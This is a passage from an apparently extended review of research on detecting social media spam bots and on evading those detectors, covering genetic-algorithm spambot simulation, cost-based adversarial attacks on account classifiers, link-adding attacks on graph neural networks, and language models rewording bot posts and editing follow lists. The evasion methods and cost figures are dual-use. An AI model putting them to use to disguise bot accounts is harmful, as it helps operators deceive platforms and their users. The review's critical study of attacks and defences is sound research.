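Two years later, some of the same researchers attacked their own detector. Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, used a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that randomly changes candidates and keeps the ones that improve. Each candidate was a group of simulated accounts, and each account was a string of 2,000 letters. In every round, the algorithm changed a few letters, joined parts of two accounts' strings and swapped accounts between groups.

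Real people's histories have some runs in common, so a group that shared too little would also look odd. The algorithm therefore tried to match the amount of similarity found among genuine users. Let pₖ be the length of the longest run shared by at least k genuine accounts and qₖ the same length for the simulated ones. The algorithm minimised a symmetric form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

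D = ½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ) ln(pₖ/qₖ).

Each term is zero when the two lengths are equal and positive otherwise. After 20,000 rounds, overall similarity within the simulated groups, measured by summing these lengths over all k, was within 3% of that among genuine users. Earlier methods, which resampled or rearranged real users' histories, had reached at most about half the similarity found among genuine users.

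The digital DNA detector had caught 85.8% of the real Amazon spammers without flagging any genuine user. But it caught only 21.0% of the simulated spambots and flagged 20% of the genuine users mixed in with them, so it could no longer tell the two apart. Its F1 score fell from 0.923 to 0.298. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is the detection rate, so it is high only if both are high. Miller and colleagues' detector caught 36% of the simulated spambots, about the same share as it had caught of the real spammers.

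The simulation started from artificial strings, not from the Amazon spammers' histories, so the drop does not compare the same accounts before and after. The simulated accounts also never had to deliver any spam, whereas a real operator would have to turn the letters back into posts that still served the campaign. That may not be difficult, because T records that an account retweeted something but not whom or when. A thousand accounts could retweet the same candidate within minutes and still have unrelated strings. But a detector that looked at whom the accounts retweeted, and how quickly, would have a good chance of finding them. The study shows that operators can defeat one measure of similarity, but not whether a large group can hide its common purpose from every measure.

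Cresci and colleagues hoped that simulated spambots would help to improve detectors before real operators adopted the same disguise. They found one promising sign, the entropy of each account's string:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln 3,

where pᵢ is now the share of actions of type i. An account that only retweets has H = 0, and one that does all three things equally often has H = 1. An account with 65% original posts, 20% replies and 15% retweets has H = 0.81, close to the average of 0.8 for genuine users. The simulated spambots averaged almost 1, so their behaviour was too evenly mixed.

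The researchers suggested adding entropy to the detector but did not build or test that version, so the simulated spambots had not yet led to a better detector. The entropy clue may also be partly an artefact of the simulation, which began with strings of half original posts, a quarter replies and a quarter retweets, for which H is already 0.95. An operator who knew about the check could start closer to 0.8 or make the search penalise unusual entropy. The finding is also odd support for group detection, because entropy is a feature of a single account, and here it exposed spambots that had escaped a comparison of the whole group.

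### How spam spreads through communities

A detector can also track how messages spread and ignore how accounts behave. Nilizadeh, Zand and colleagues (2017), in *POISED*, started from the idea that ordinary messages spread mainly among people who share an interest. A joke about football, for example, mostly reaches groups of friends who talk about football. Spam from scattered fraudulent or hijacked accounts turns up in groups that have no interest in it.

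POISED divides the follow graph into communities, which are sets of users with many connections among themselves, and identifies the topics each community discusses. It then groups messages with four consecutive words in common, as COMPA did, and records the communities in which each group appeared. Suppose two copies of a message appear in a community that discusses football and cooking, and one copy in a community that discusses football and films. Football is counted three times, cooking twice and films once, so their shares are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A classifier learns which patterns of shares are typical of spam, without needing the topic of the message itself.

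Nilizadeh and colleagues tested POISED on about 1.3 million tweets from 202 neighbourhoods, each made up of a user, the user's followers and the accounts the user followed. Security researchers had labelled the groups of messages by hand. POISED caught 93% of the spam with 91% precision, though these figures count automatic posts from apps such as fitness trackers as spam. It also worked fairly early in a message's spread, catching 75% of the spam with data from only a fifth of the communities the message would reach.

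The researchers then simulated an operator who controls accounts in some of the communities and makes spam spread there exactly as a chosen harmless message had. In the remaining communities, the spam spread as before.

| Communities with imitation | Spam only in the test data | Similar spam also in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| None | F1 about 90% | F1 about 90% |
| 30% | Precision 75%, detection rate 52% | Precision 82%, detection rate 87% |
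| All | F1 15% | F1 65% |

Nilizadeh and colleagues call the attack in the last column poisoning, but the added spam carried correct labels, so it worked much like retraining on disguised spam. With imitation in 30% of communities, the added spam helped the classifier a great deal, because it could learn from the places where spam still spread abnormally. With imitation everywhere, the F1 of 65% was slightly lower than a classifier would get by calling everything spam. The test used equal numbers of spam and harmless examples, so that classifier would have a precision of 50%, a detection rate of 100% and an F1 of 67%. Retraining on the same features cannot separate spam from harmless messages once both spread in exactly the same way.

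Full imitation would be difficult, however. The 300 neighbourhoods that the researchers first collected contained 2,283 communities with an average of about 30 members, and Twitter as a whole has vastly more. The operator would need as many accounts as there were real users who posted the harmless message, with accounts in every community it reached, and would have to know how often each community had posted it. To get the accounts accepted, the operator would have to connect them to members and post about the right topics. Even then, the spam could go only where the harmless message had gone.

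A fraudulent account cost a few cents in 2013, but getting it into a community takes work. A hijacked account already belongs to one. A thief with millions of hijacked accounts would have accounts in many communities, but would still have to leave most of them unused for any one message.

An easier way for operators to evade detection is to vary their wording, as they could against COMPA. Nilizadeh and colleagues proposed more flexible measures of similarity but did not test them. A campaign with few accounts could also escape detection, though it would reach few people.

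### Later tests of the group argument

Research quickly moved toward group detection, as Cresci and colleagues had recommended. According to *A Decade of Social Bot Detection* (2020), 2018 was the first year in which new group detectors outnumbered new single-account detectors. Researchers had come to favor the group approach, but later experiments gave it more mixed support.

One problem was the claim that individual social spambots were indistinguishable from people, because a classifier trained for the purpose could tell them apart by their words. *Twitter Bot Detection Using Bidirectional Long Short-term Memory Neural Networks* (2020) describes a neural network that reads only the text of tweets. On the same two test sets, it performed about as well as digital DNA, with a detection rate 0.4 percentage points higher on the political accounts and the same accuracy on the Amazon spammers.

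In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) found that a single yes-or-no question about an account could separate people from bots with 98% accuracy in the collection that Cresci and colleagues had published. At least two different questions worked. They concluded that one of them worked because of how the human accounts had been collected, through a project on how people use Twitter during natural disasters. They report that all of these people had tweeted the word "earthquake".

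A rule like that would be useless on Twitter itself. Hays and colleagues found the same weakness in most of the public collections they examined, and classifiers trained on one collection did poorly on others. High scores on the 2017 accounts are therefore weak evidence that a detector trained on them works. The poor results of BotOrNot and of Yang and colleagues' detector are less affected, because both were trained on other data.

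Group methods also performed worse on new data. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *TwiBot-20*, collected 229,573 accounts by following connections out from users in politics, business, entertainment and sport. They retested established detectors, including digital DNA, which did not reach their earlier performance. The test was hard for digital DNA because a broad sample may contain only a few accounts from any one campaign, leaving little or no shared behaviour to detect.

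The labels may also have put group detection at a disadvantage. Feng and colleagues had five people judge each account, using signs such as repeated posts and irrelevant links, and for most accounts they accepted a label when four agreed. In the 2017 experiment, people judging accounts this way had mistaken three quarters of the social spambots for humans. If *TwiBot-20* contains similar accounts, many of them are probably labelled "human", and a detector that recognised them as bots would be marked wrong.

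A broader form of the group argument has held up better. *TwiBot-22* (2022) reports a retest of 35 detectors on nine collections. On the two largest and most varied, the five best detectors all used the follow graph, and they beat the average by 13.8% and 8.2%. Most such detectors judge an account partly by the accounts it is connected to, rather than searching for synchronised behaviour. An operator cannot change these connections as easily as a profile. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a review of the field, still describes groups as the main focus of work on the newest bots, but adds that accounts run partly by software and partly by a person are especially hard to detect. By then researchers had also learned to fool graph detectors by adding a few well-chosen connections.

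## Adversarial examples for accounts and follow graphs, from 2018

The 2019 genetic algorithm rewrote the histories of whole groups of simulated accounts. Other searches for adversarial examples have changed the features of one account at a time, or the links between accounts. The idea comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to pixels can make a classifier mislabel a picture, but researchers had to replace most of the methods.

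### Why methods for images do not carry over

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier usually looks for a picture x′ that raises the classifier's error as far as possible while staying close to the original picture x:

maximise error(x′) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε,

where ‖x′ − x‖ measures the change in the pixels and ε is a limit small enough to keep the change invisible. If the classifier is a neural network, the attacker can calculate how the error responds to each pixel and shift all the pixels slightly in the harmful direction.

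When applied to an account, this procedure tends to produce lists of numbers that no account could have. For example, a feature that records whether an account has used a certain app can be 0 or 1 but not 0.3. Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues (2018) argue in *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* that security tests borrowed from image recognition are therefore hard to apply to detectors of bots, spam or malware.

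The limit on visible change also serves little purpose for accounts. It keeps an altered picture showing what it showed before, but a spam account remains a spam account however much its operator alters it. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) gives the example of a fraudster who changes a payment from $200 to $2,000 and sends it from an iPhone instead of an Android phone. It makes little sense to ask whether anyone would perceive the switch of phones, and the fraudster doesn't care. A spam operator is limited by the cost of the changes, which differs greatly between features. Some changes, such as making an account younger, are impossible.

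Many features are also linked, so an account that posts more also changes its posting rate and its average likes per post. Kulynych and colleagues left three such features out of their experiments, including the ratio of followers to accounts followed, because without the original posts they could not work out how changes to other features would affect these three.

*Securing Behavior-based Opinion Spam Detection* (Ge, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies fake product reviews, where the links between features are especially tight. Suppose a product has 100 reviews with an average of two stars, and its seller wants an average of four. That takes 200 fake five-star reviews, since (200 + 1,000)/300 = 4. But those reviews would also raise the number of reviews per week, the share of positive ones and the difference between the latest ratings and earlier ones, all of which detectors measure. The seller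 cannot set each feature separately, because the same reviews affect all of them.

Ge and colleagues wrote a program, EMERAL, that plans such campaigns under these constraints. It looks for the mixture of ratings that is closest to the product's past ratings among those that would raise the average by the desired amount. It limits how many reviews the spammer adds in one period, and if no mixture satisfies every constraint, the spammer skips that period. Even successful evasion slows a campaign in their setting, because the average can rise only as fast as the constraints allow. Ge and colleagues found only nine combinations of signals that were profitable to evade.

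### Finding the cheapest change

Kulynych and colleagues returned to the minimum-cost problem of the early e-mail studies but treated it as a search through a graph. Each point in the graph is a possible version of the account, and arrows connect each version to those the operator can reach with a single change. Each arrow has a cost. The best evasion is the path with the lowest total cost from the original account to any version that the detector labels legitimate.

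The invented detector from the beginning illustrates this. It flagged scores above 2, and the five-week-old account with links in 80% of its posts scored 3.66. Suppose sellers offer age only in whole years, at 0.5 per year, and the operator reduces the link share in steps of two percentage points, at a cost of 0.2 each. Each year of age lowers the score by 0.4, and each step lowers it by 0.08. Rounding the earlier answer of 4.15 years up to five costs 2.5, but four years and one step cost only 2.2 and bring the score down to 1.98.

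Dozens of features allow far too many versions of an account to try them all, so Kulynych and colleagues used A*, a standard search method. For each version, A* adds the money already spent to an estimate of the money still needed, and it always continues from the version with the lowest total. In the example, age gives the largest reduction in score per unit of money, 0.8, so the estimate for an account that still has to lower its score by 1.66 is 1.66/0.8 = 2.075, the least it could spend. The search can stop when the version with the lowest total passes the detector, because the estimates are never too high and every alternative must therefore cost at least as much.

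This guarantees that no cheaper evasion exists for that account, detector and list of permitted changes and prices. The real minimum cost may be lower if the list leaves out something an operator could do, or higher if it includes something impossible. The attacker also needs to know the detector's weights to calculate the estimates.

Kulynych and colleagues tested the method on 1,289 Twitter accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers, which people had labelled as bots or humans. The bot label covered automated accounts in general, not only spam. Their linear detector was 88% accurate, compared with 65% for always choosing the more common label. They divided each numerical feature into 20 ranges with about equal numbers of accounts, and counted a move to the next range as one change.

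The operator needed an average of 2.2 changes to reverse the label on the 41 test accounts that the detector had labelled bots, and 3.9 to make the detector at least 75% confident that an account was human. These figures assume that raising or lowering any feature, including age, is equally difficult. A single change may also be substantial, since moving up one range could take a few more posts for a quiet account and a great many for a busy one.

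Even so, the test showed how misleading the methods for images could be. Kulynych and colleagues also calculated the usual robustness measure, which allows features to take any value. The true minimum was up to 26 times as high as this measure for the simple attack and up to 486 times as high for the confident one, so a platform that relied on the usual measure would have thought its detector much weaker than it was.

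An operator who does not know the detector can alter accounts to fool a different one and hope the same changes work on both. Kulynych and colleagues tried their altered accounts on four other classifiers trained on the same data. Between 38% and 74% of the accounts that had barely passed the linear detector also fooled the others. That rose to between 84% and 100% for accounts altered until the linear detector was 75% confident they were human. The smallest changes that evade a detector often exploit a quirk of that detector, while larger ones make the account look more like a human's in general, which is closer to what this report calls mimicry.

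### What evasion costs in dollars

In a second test, Kulynych and colleagues measured changes by their market price instead of counting them. They had found services that charged about $2 to write a post or reply and about 2.5 cents for a like or retweet. The operator could buy these four actions but could not remove anything or change the other features.

| Goal | Accounts for which an evasion existed | Average cost | Highest cost |
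|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse the label | 70% | $35.70 | $281.60 |
| At least 75% confidence in "human" | 19% | $57.60 | $218.20 |

The averages cover only the accounts for which an evasion existed, which is why the highest cost is lower for the harder goal. Accounts that the detector rated as bots with more than about 80% confidence could rarely escape, however much the operator spent. Kulynych and colleagues describe the costs as lower bounds, and the true cost of likes may be much higher. Two of the features were averages per post, and the costs appear to be based only on the change in the average. On an account with 200 posts, raising the average by one like takes 200 likes, or $5. But an operator who uses software to write the posts would pay much less than $2 for each.

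The average of $35.70 for disguising an account would have bought almost 900 new accounts at the median price that Thomas and colleagues had paid in 2013. Even the cheapest disguise may therefore be irrelevant to a spammer who can let the platform suspend an account and replace it.

Like Dalvi and colleagues in their e-mail game, Kireev and colleagues count what an evasion earns as well as what it costs. They define its utility as

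u = g − c,

where g is what the operator gains from the account if it passes and c is the cost of the changes. The operator goes ahead only if u is at least some margin τ. If the account in the example would earn 3, evasion at 2.2 leaves a profit of 0.8. An operator who insists on a profit of 1 would abandon it. An account that would earn 10 can bear much more expensive changes, so a detector has to resist larger changes on valuable accounts than on worthless ones.

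Their search is simpler than A*. At each step it makes the change that moves the detector's score most per dollar, and it never reconsiders earlier changes. It needs only the detector's scores, not its weights, but it can miss the cheapest evasion. In a comparison with the true minimum cost, the typical evasion it found matched the minimum, but the average cost was 1.8 times the minimum, and a few evasions cost more than 100 times as much as they needed to. It also found more evasions, and cheaper ones, than a method adapted from image attacks.

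Kireev and colleagues tested it on more than 3,400 Twitter accounts, again labelled as bots or humans. They assumed that an operator could buy older accounts, likes and retweets. Averaged over three kinds of classifier, the attack succeeded on 80% of the correctly classified accounts with a budget of $1,000 per account, and on 87% with no spending limit. When each evasion had to earn at least as much as it cost, the attack succeeded on only 22%.

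The drop from 80% to 22% depends on how much the researchers assumed an account was worth, so neither figure measures how many real spam accounts could evade a detector. But both figures come from the same detectors and accounts. Reporting only the 80% figure would have made the detectors look almost useless, even though most of the evasions would have lost money.

### Defences that limit a feature's influence

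The simplest defence is for the detector to ignore every feature that an operator can buy, so that changing those features has no effect on the score. Kireev and colleagues used such detectors as a benchmark, and the accuracy lost by ignoring the features varied widely between three applications.

| Task | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without the changeable features | Accuracy of guessing |
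|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Fraudulent payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Loan defaults | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

On Twitter, complete protection against changes in account age, likes and retweets lowered detection performance by only 0.2 percentage points, so the vulnerable detectors had hardly needed those features. The guarantee covers only those three features. An operator can still change posts and replies, which the earlier study had treated as things an operator could buy. A detector that ignored every feature an operator can buy might have few left to use.

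A milder defence keeps a feature but limits its influence. The designer chooses a rule that the detector must obey for every possible account and then proves it does. Tests on a sample of accounts cannot replace the proof, since an attacker needs only one exception.

One such rule is monotonicity. A detector's score f is monotonic in a feature if raising that feature alone never lowers the score. If f is monotonic in the number of followers, buying followers cannot directly help a spam account, but the detector can no longer treat a large following as a sign of legitimacy. The invented detector's score always falls as an account gets older, so it is monotonic in the opposite direction and gives no protection against an operator who buys old accounts.

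Stability limits how much a feature can matter in either direction. It requires that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ k

for any two accounts x and x′ that differ only in that feature, where k is a fixed number. Suppose the invented detector stops counting age after three years, so that age lowers the score by at most 1.2. The detector is then stable in age with k = 1.2.

Under a related rule, if an account's score is high enough, no change to the cheap features alone may get it past the detector. With age capped, any account that scores above 3.2 stays above the threshold of 2 whatever age the operator buys. The operator in the example can then lower the score only to 2.5 by buying age, and has to give up some of the links to get below the threshold.

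The cap also makes the detector wrongly flag the small newspaper, which posted only links and previously passed because its account was six years old. Its score is now 4 + 0.05 − 1.2 = 2.85.

The rules are easy to check by hand for a score that is a simple sum, but proving that they hold for a neural network or a large set of decision trees requires software. They also barely cover combinations of changes. Kireev and colleagues note that earlier robust training methods for decision trees, including one by Chen and colleagues, set a separate limit for each feature. Under these limits, changing ten features counts as no harder than changing one, but a real operator has to pay for all ten.

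### Training on attacks

Adversarial training takes the total cost into account but gives up the proof. At each step of training, a program looks for the change within an assumed budget that would fool the current detector most, and the detector then learns to classify the altered example correctly. In Kireev and colleagues' version, the training solves

min over θ of max over x′ of loss(f_θ(x′), y), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

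where θ stands for the detector's weights, y is the correct label and ε is now the attacker's budget.

A search like the one they used for attacks needs thousands of scores per example, which is too slow for training. So during training they let the features take fractional values and searched a larger, smoother region that contained all the changes within the attacker's budget. Some of the altered examples could not exist in reality. This would be a flaw in an attack, but in training it mostly means that the detector is trained against more changes than it will face, which may reduce its accuracy somewhat.

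Kireev and colleagues did not try adversarial training on the Twitter accounts, because dropping the changeable features had left almost nothing to gain. On payments and loans, adversarial training worked when the defender had estimated the attacker's budget correctly. Attackers then had to spend more than that budget to make a profit. If the defender had prepared for a budget of 10 and the attacker spent 1,000, the attacker still made a large profit.

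The defense's success also depended on what the defender assumed about the attacker's aims. Training against an attacker with a fixed budget for every example protects all examples equally, including many not worth attacking. On the loan data, this did little against an attacker who chose targets by profit, and in one setting it increased the attacker's gains. Training that assumed a larger budget for valuable examples worked against both kinds of attacker. With the assumed profit margin set at $1 million, it reduced the attack's success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy.

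Ge and colleagues used a similar defence for reviews. They generated several kinds of fake-review campaign with EMERAL and trained a detector, DETER, on them. Their data covered businesses with long review histories: 383 Amazon products with nearly 1.2 million reviews, and 327 restaurants on Yelp with about 247,000. DETER found the manipulated periods more accurately than any single signal, simple combinations of signals, or groups of classifiers trained on the same campaigns.

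They conclude that one could publish DETER without helping spammers. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a test in which the same program generated the attacks for both training and evaluation. A spammer with a copy of DETER could plan a campaign against it, and some of EMERAL's campaigns had already evaded all the older signals. Training on generated attacks protects against similar attacks, but spammers can look for different ones.

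### When more freedom led to fewer successes

In *BotSSCL*, Akhtar, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2024) tried to make a detector harder to manipulate by changing how it learns. They trained a neural network to match each account with a copy in which 60% of the features had been replaced at random with values from other accounts. A simple linear classifier then separates bots from humans using what the network has learned. On a set of Twitter accounts that other detectors had found difficult, BotSSCL reached an F1 score of 79%, compared with 73% for Botometer.

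To test how well BotSSCL resists evasion, Akhtar and colleagues assumed an operator with about $1,000 and 1,000 fake accounts, who can try out changes and see whether BotSSCL's classification changes. They ran an existing attack program on 200 accounts in four tests, allowing it to change different features in each.

| Features the program could change | Accounts whose label changed | Success rate | Running time |
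|---|---|---|---|
| Followers and accounts followed | 1 | 0.5% | 10 hours |
| Words, likes and retweets per post | 5 | 2.5% | 9 hours |
| Highest number of posts per hour and per day | 25 | 12.5% | 3 hours |
| All seven | 8 | 4.0% | 19.5 hours |

An operator who can change all seven features can also leave five of them alone, so each of the 25 evasions in the third test was also available in the fourth. The true success rate with all seven features must therefore be at least 12.5%, higher than the 4% that Akhtar and colleagues emphasise in their summary as an adversary's success rate. In the fourth test, the program missed most of the evasions it had found in the third.

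The program cannot have tried all possible combinations, although Akhtar and colleagues write that it does. The two timing features alone allow about 20,000 combinations if they change in whole-number steps, up to the limits of 100 posts an hour and 200 a day. With all seven features, the permitted ranges allow roughly 10¹⁷, far more than any computer could test in 19.5 hours. As the number of combinations grew, the program tested a smaller share of them. The 4% therefore depends as much on the program as on BotSSCL, and a better search could raise it.

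The 12.5% is not a reliable estimate of how many bots could escape either. Only 100 of the 200 accounts were bots. The rest belonged to humans, and making BotSSCL label a human as a bot is not an evasion. Akhtar and colleagues do not report how many of the 25 successes in the timing test were bots, so the share of bots that escaped could be anywhere from zero to a quarter.

They argue that changes in timing would not help an operator much anyway, since bots have to post often to make a topic trend. That may be true for one account, but an operator with 1,000 accounts can have each of them post rarely and still produce many posts.

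Akhtar and colleagues also attribute part of the resistance to the network's first step, which combines the raw features into new ones. This step makes the detector harder to interpret, but the attack did not require interpreting it, because the attack program changed the raw features and checked the detector's output.

### Detectors that use the follow graph

The attacks so far leave an account's connections alone, apart from the number of them. Most of the best detectors in the 2022 retest used the follow graph, often through a graph neural network. This is a neural network that describes each account partly by its neighbours, the accounts it is linked to. In each layer, it combines an account's description with a summary of its neighbours' descriptions:

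h_v⁽ˡ⁾ = σ(h_v⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ ⊕ AGG(h_w⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ for all neighbours w of v)).

Here h_v⁽ˡ⁾ is the description of account v after layer l, AGG is a summary such as the average, ⊕ combines the two parts, and σ is a simple non-linear function. With two layers, an account's description also depends on its neighbours' neighbours.

A much simplified example shows how an attacker can use links. Suppose each account has a suspicion value between 0 and 1, and the detector averages the account's own value with the mean value of its neighbours, flagging anything above 0.5. A spam account with a value of 0.6 and two neighbours at 0.8 scores 0.7. If it acquires links to four ordinary users at 0.1, the neighbours' mean drops to 0.33 and the score to 0.47, so it passes without any change to its profile or posts. If it had started with 200 neighbours at 0.8, the same four links would have lowered its score only to 0.69.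 Links from spam accounts can also make an ordinary user look suspicious.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, is a natural way to choose such links. Le, Tran-Thanh and Lee used it against bot detectors in *Socialbots on Fire* (2022), treating a bot's behaviour as a series of decisions on real social networks. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (not the team behind the 2011 Twitter study) considered those detectors rather primitive, and in *ROBCTRL* (2025) they attacked detectors based on graph neural networks instead. Their attack assumes an operator who cannot see the detector and can only add links between accounts the operator controls and other accounts.

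### How RoBCtrl works

The simulated operator controls 200 accounts of three kinds. A hundred are simple automated bots and 50 are more elaborate bots with fuller profiles, all taken from existing data. A diffusion model creates each of the remaining 50 by adding random noise to a real user's features and then removing it step by step, which produces a slightly different copy. These copies are meant to represent profiles that an operator has stolen and rewritten.

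Because the operator cannot see the real detector, RoBCtrl trains a substitute on the same kind of data. For each target account, three learning programs, one for each kind of bot, each propose an account to link to the target. RoBCtrl adds one of the proposed links and checks how the substitute labels the target. The programs receive a reward of 1 if the substitute now mislabels the target and −1 if it does not. Over many rounds, they learn which links are likely to change the label. Finally, RoBCtrl gives the altered graph to the real detector. That detector was trained on the original graph, so this is evasion rather than poisoning, although the paper calls the altered graph "poisoned".

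Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested six general types of graph neural network on four collections of accounts. They added links equal to 15% of the existing number on the small Cresci-15 collection, 4% on TwiBot-20 and MGTAB-Large, and 0.35% on MGTAB, which is very densely connected. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack.

| Detector | Cresci-15 | TwiBot-20 | MGTAB-Large | MGTAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
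| GCN | 91.8% → 63.2% | 79.1% → 71.9% | 83.3% → 70.8% | 78.5% → 76.1% |
| GAT | 92.0% → 48.2% | 85.5% → 54.1% | 83.4% → 72.2% | 73.0% → 72.2% |
| GraphSAGE | 95.1% → 56.6% | 85.4% → 84.0% | 86.5% → 84.6% | 85.7% → 83.4% |
| AirGNN | 94.4% → 45.2% | 72.7% → 55.3% | 81.9% → 72.1% | 72.4% → 72.2% |
| APPNP | 94.6% → 49.3% | 76.2% → 65.1% | 84.0% → 72.2% | 83.7% → 77.1% |
| SGC | 92.0% → 53.3% | 78.4% → 69.1% | 81.8% → 72.0% | 75.8% → 74.1% |
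| Always choosing the commoner label | 63.2% | 55.7% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The last row shows how a rule that labels everyone human would score, given the numbers of bots and humans in each collection. On MGTAB-Large, five of the six detectors lost 10 to 12 percentage points, which left them no better than that rule. On MGTAB, GAT and AirGNN lost less than one point, but they were no better than the rule even before the attack, so their small losses don't show that they resist it.

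An operator apparently gains more from well-placed links than from convincing profiles. RoBCtrl lowered GAT's accuracy on TwiBot-20 by 31 points, while adding the same number of links at random lowered it by only 0.2. The attack reduced GAT's accuracy to 59.5% with only the simple automated bots, and adding the diffusion model's accounts to the other two kinds lowered it by a further 0.3 points.

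A second set of experiments in the same paper gives quite different losses. In the main comparison, the six detectors lost an average of 41 points of accuracy on Cresci-15 and 2 on MGTAB. In the second set, they lost 15 and 13 under the same attack. The main comparison used a single random starting point, while the second set reports averages with their spread. Some detectors also started with much higher accuracy on MGTAB in the second set, which left more room for it to fall. The attack reduces accuracy in both sets, but the exact figure for any one detector is not very reliable.

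### How realistic the attack is

Adding links is one of the few things operators can do cheaply and in bulk. RoBCtrl treats links more realistically than older attacks on graph neural networks, which could change links between any two accounts, including accounts the operator didn't control. But it assumes that the operator can see every account's posts, profile and connections, and knows whether some of them are bots. Akhtar and colleagues needed data for only a few thousand accounts, but they left out connections, partly because Twitter had restricted automated access to them.

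The 50 generated accounts exist only as lists of features. Nobody created profiles and posts with those features, so RoBCtrl leaves unsolved the difficulty that set accounts apart from images. The simulation also lets the operator add all the links without losing any accounts. On TwiBot-20, the operator added about 9,100 links, an average of 46 for each controlled account.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues found that the attack hardly changed the overall shape of the graph. On TwiBot-20, the average number of links per account rose from 1.97 to 2.01. But that average covers almost 230,000 accounts, so a large change in 200 of them could barely affect it. A detector that looked for accounts with many new links to the same targets might detect such a change.

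The results also do not show how many spam accounts would escape, because the paper reports only accuracy, which counts missed bots and wrongly flagged humans together. After the attack, bots and real users had more links between them, which could cause either error. If most of the errors were humans mistaken for bots, RoBCtrl would be more useful for getting innocent users suspended, or for making a platform abandon its detector, than for protecting spam accounts.

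Yang, Zeng and colleagues did not test any defence, but one of the six detectors, GraphSAGE, lost only 1.4 points on TwiBot-20 and 1.9 on MGTAB-Large, both large collections. GraphSAGE uses only a random sample of each account's neighbours, and the researchers suggest that the sample left out most of the few added links. On Cresci-15, which has fewer than three links per account, it had few neighbours to sample from and lost 39 points.

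Sampling therefore offers no guarantee, and an operator who knew about it could add more links to fewer targets. Yang, Zeng and colleagues recommend that platforms look for suspicious groups instead of single accounts and include adversarial examples in training.

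## Language models that rewrite spam, 2023 to 2026

The accounts that RoBCtrl generated had no posts. A language model, a program that learns to write by processing large amounts of text, can write posts for such accounts for almost nothing. Kulynych and colleagues had assumed a cost of roughly $2 per post.

Ferrara (2023), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, a review published within months of ChatGPT's release, warned that detectors relying on linguistic patterns or other content features might no longer distinguish bots from people. This reasoning is plausible. Repeated phrases and typical spam words gave accounts away because operators used templates and crude rewording software, and operators with language models don't need either. Language models can also reword text in languages such as Arabic, for which spammers apparently lacked rewriting software in 2014.

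Ferrara's evidence was indirect, however. It included 2019 studies in which people and classifiers already had trouble recognising text from much weaker models. The review did not measure how many more spam accounts would escape a detector.

### Reworded posts and edited follow lists

In *What Does the Bot Say?*, Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024) used ChatGPT and LLaMA2-70B to alter the bot accounts in TwiBot-20, a Twitter dataset that some of them had built, and left the human accounts unchanged. They then measured how much worse detectors performed.

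The models reworded posts in four ways. In the simplest, the model received only a request to make a post sound like a real user's. In the second, it received similar posts by real users to imitate. In the third, a separate classifier scored each draft, and the model revised it over five rounds to lower the score. In the fourth, the model described how human and bot posts on a subject differed before rewriting the bot's post. The models could also suggest accounts for a bot to follow or unfollow.

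Feng and colleagues tested six detectors on the altered bots. These were BotPercent, which did not use the follow graph in these tests, BotRGCN, which is a graph neural network, and four versions of ChatGPT that the team had further trained on 1,000 labelled accounts. The table gives each detector's lowest accuracy under each kind of attack.

| Detector | Unaltered bots | Posts reworded | Follow lists edited | Both |
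|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotPercent | 75.5% | 64.9% | no effect | 64.9% |
| BotRGCN | 73.7% | 70.2% | 59.6% | 57.1% |
| ChatGPT with posts and profile | 86.2% | 83.5% | no effect | 83.5% |
| ChatGPT with neighbours in random order | 89.0% | 86.8% | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| ChatGPT with most similar neighbours first | 88.4% | 80.5% | 85.5% | 80.8% |
| Majority vote of ChatGPT detectors | 89.9% | 85.0% | 86.3% | 85.0% |

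The first figure for BotPercent is doubtful. Another table in the paper lists its accuracy as 84.5% and gives 75.5% for a different detector, RoBERTa. If BotPercent started at 84.5%, rewording lowered its accuracy by almost 20 percentage points instead of 11.

The University of Washington publicised the study as showing that bots based on language models reduced the performance of existing detectors by 30%. That figure is the largest loss for any detector. It occurred when LLaMA2 edited the bots' follow lists and left their posts unchanged, which lowered BotRGCN's F1 score from 0.766 to 0.539, a relative drop of 29.6%. Rewording the posts alone lowered the same detector's F1 to 0.715 at worst, a drop of about 7%. As in the RoBCtrl experiments, a detector that relied on the follow graph was most vulnerable to changes in the graph.

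Unfollowing accounts worked better on average than following new ones. Feng and colleagues suggest that a model can more easily identify a connection that reveals a bot than choose a good new one from five strangers. A real spammer, though, might be less willing to unfollow intended victims.

The detectors built on ChatGPT lost less accuracy, but accuracy understates the damage because rewording affects only the bots, which made up a little over half of the accounts. The majority vote's accuracy fell by only 4.9 percentage points after the most effective rewording, but the published precision and F1 scores imply that the share of bots it missed more than quadrupled, from about 2% to 11%.

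Feng and colleagues also checked whether the reworded posts kept their content, since a spam post still has to sell something. They used another model, GPT-4, to rate the similarity of the old and new versions on a four-point scale, and the ratings indicated that the content had mostly survived. This is only a partial check, because a post can keep its subject and still lose the part that makes people click. The bots in TwiBot-20 also included many kinds of automated accounts besides spammers.

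### Small language models as detectors

A language model can also judge accounts by following written instructions, without training on labelled examples. Orenstein and Birman (2026), in *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, tested this on 1,000 bots and 1,000 humans from TwiBot-20, using three small models that anyone can download (Llama-3-8B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B). Each model read an account's profile data and posts and answered "bot" or "human".

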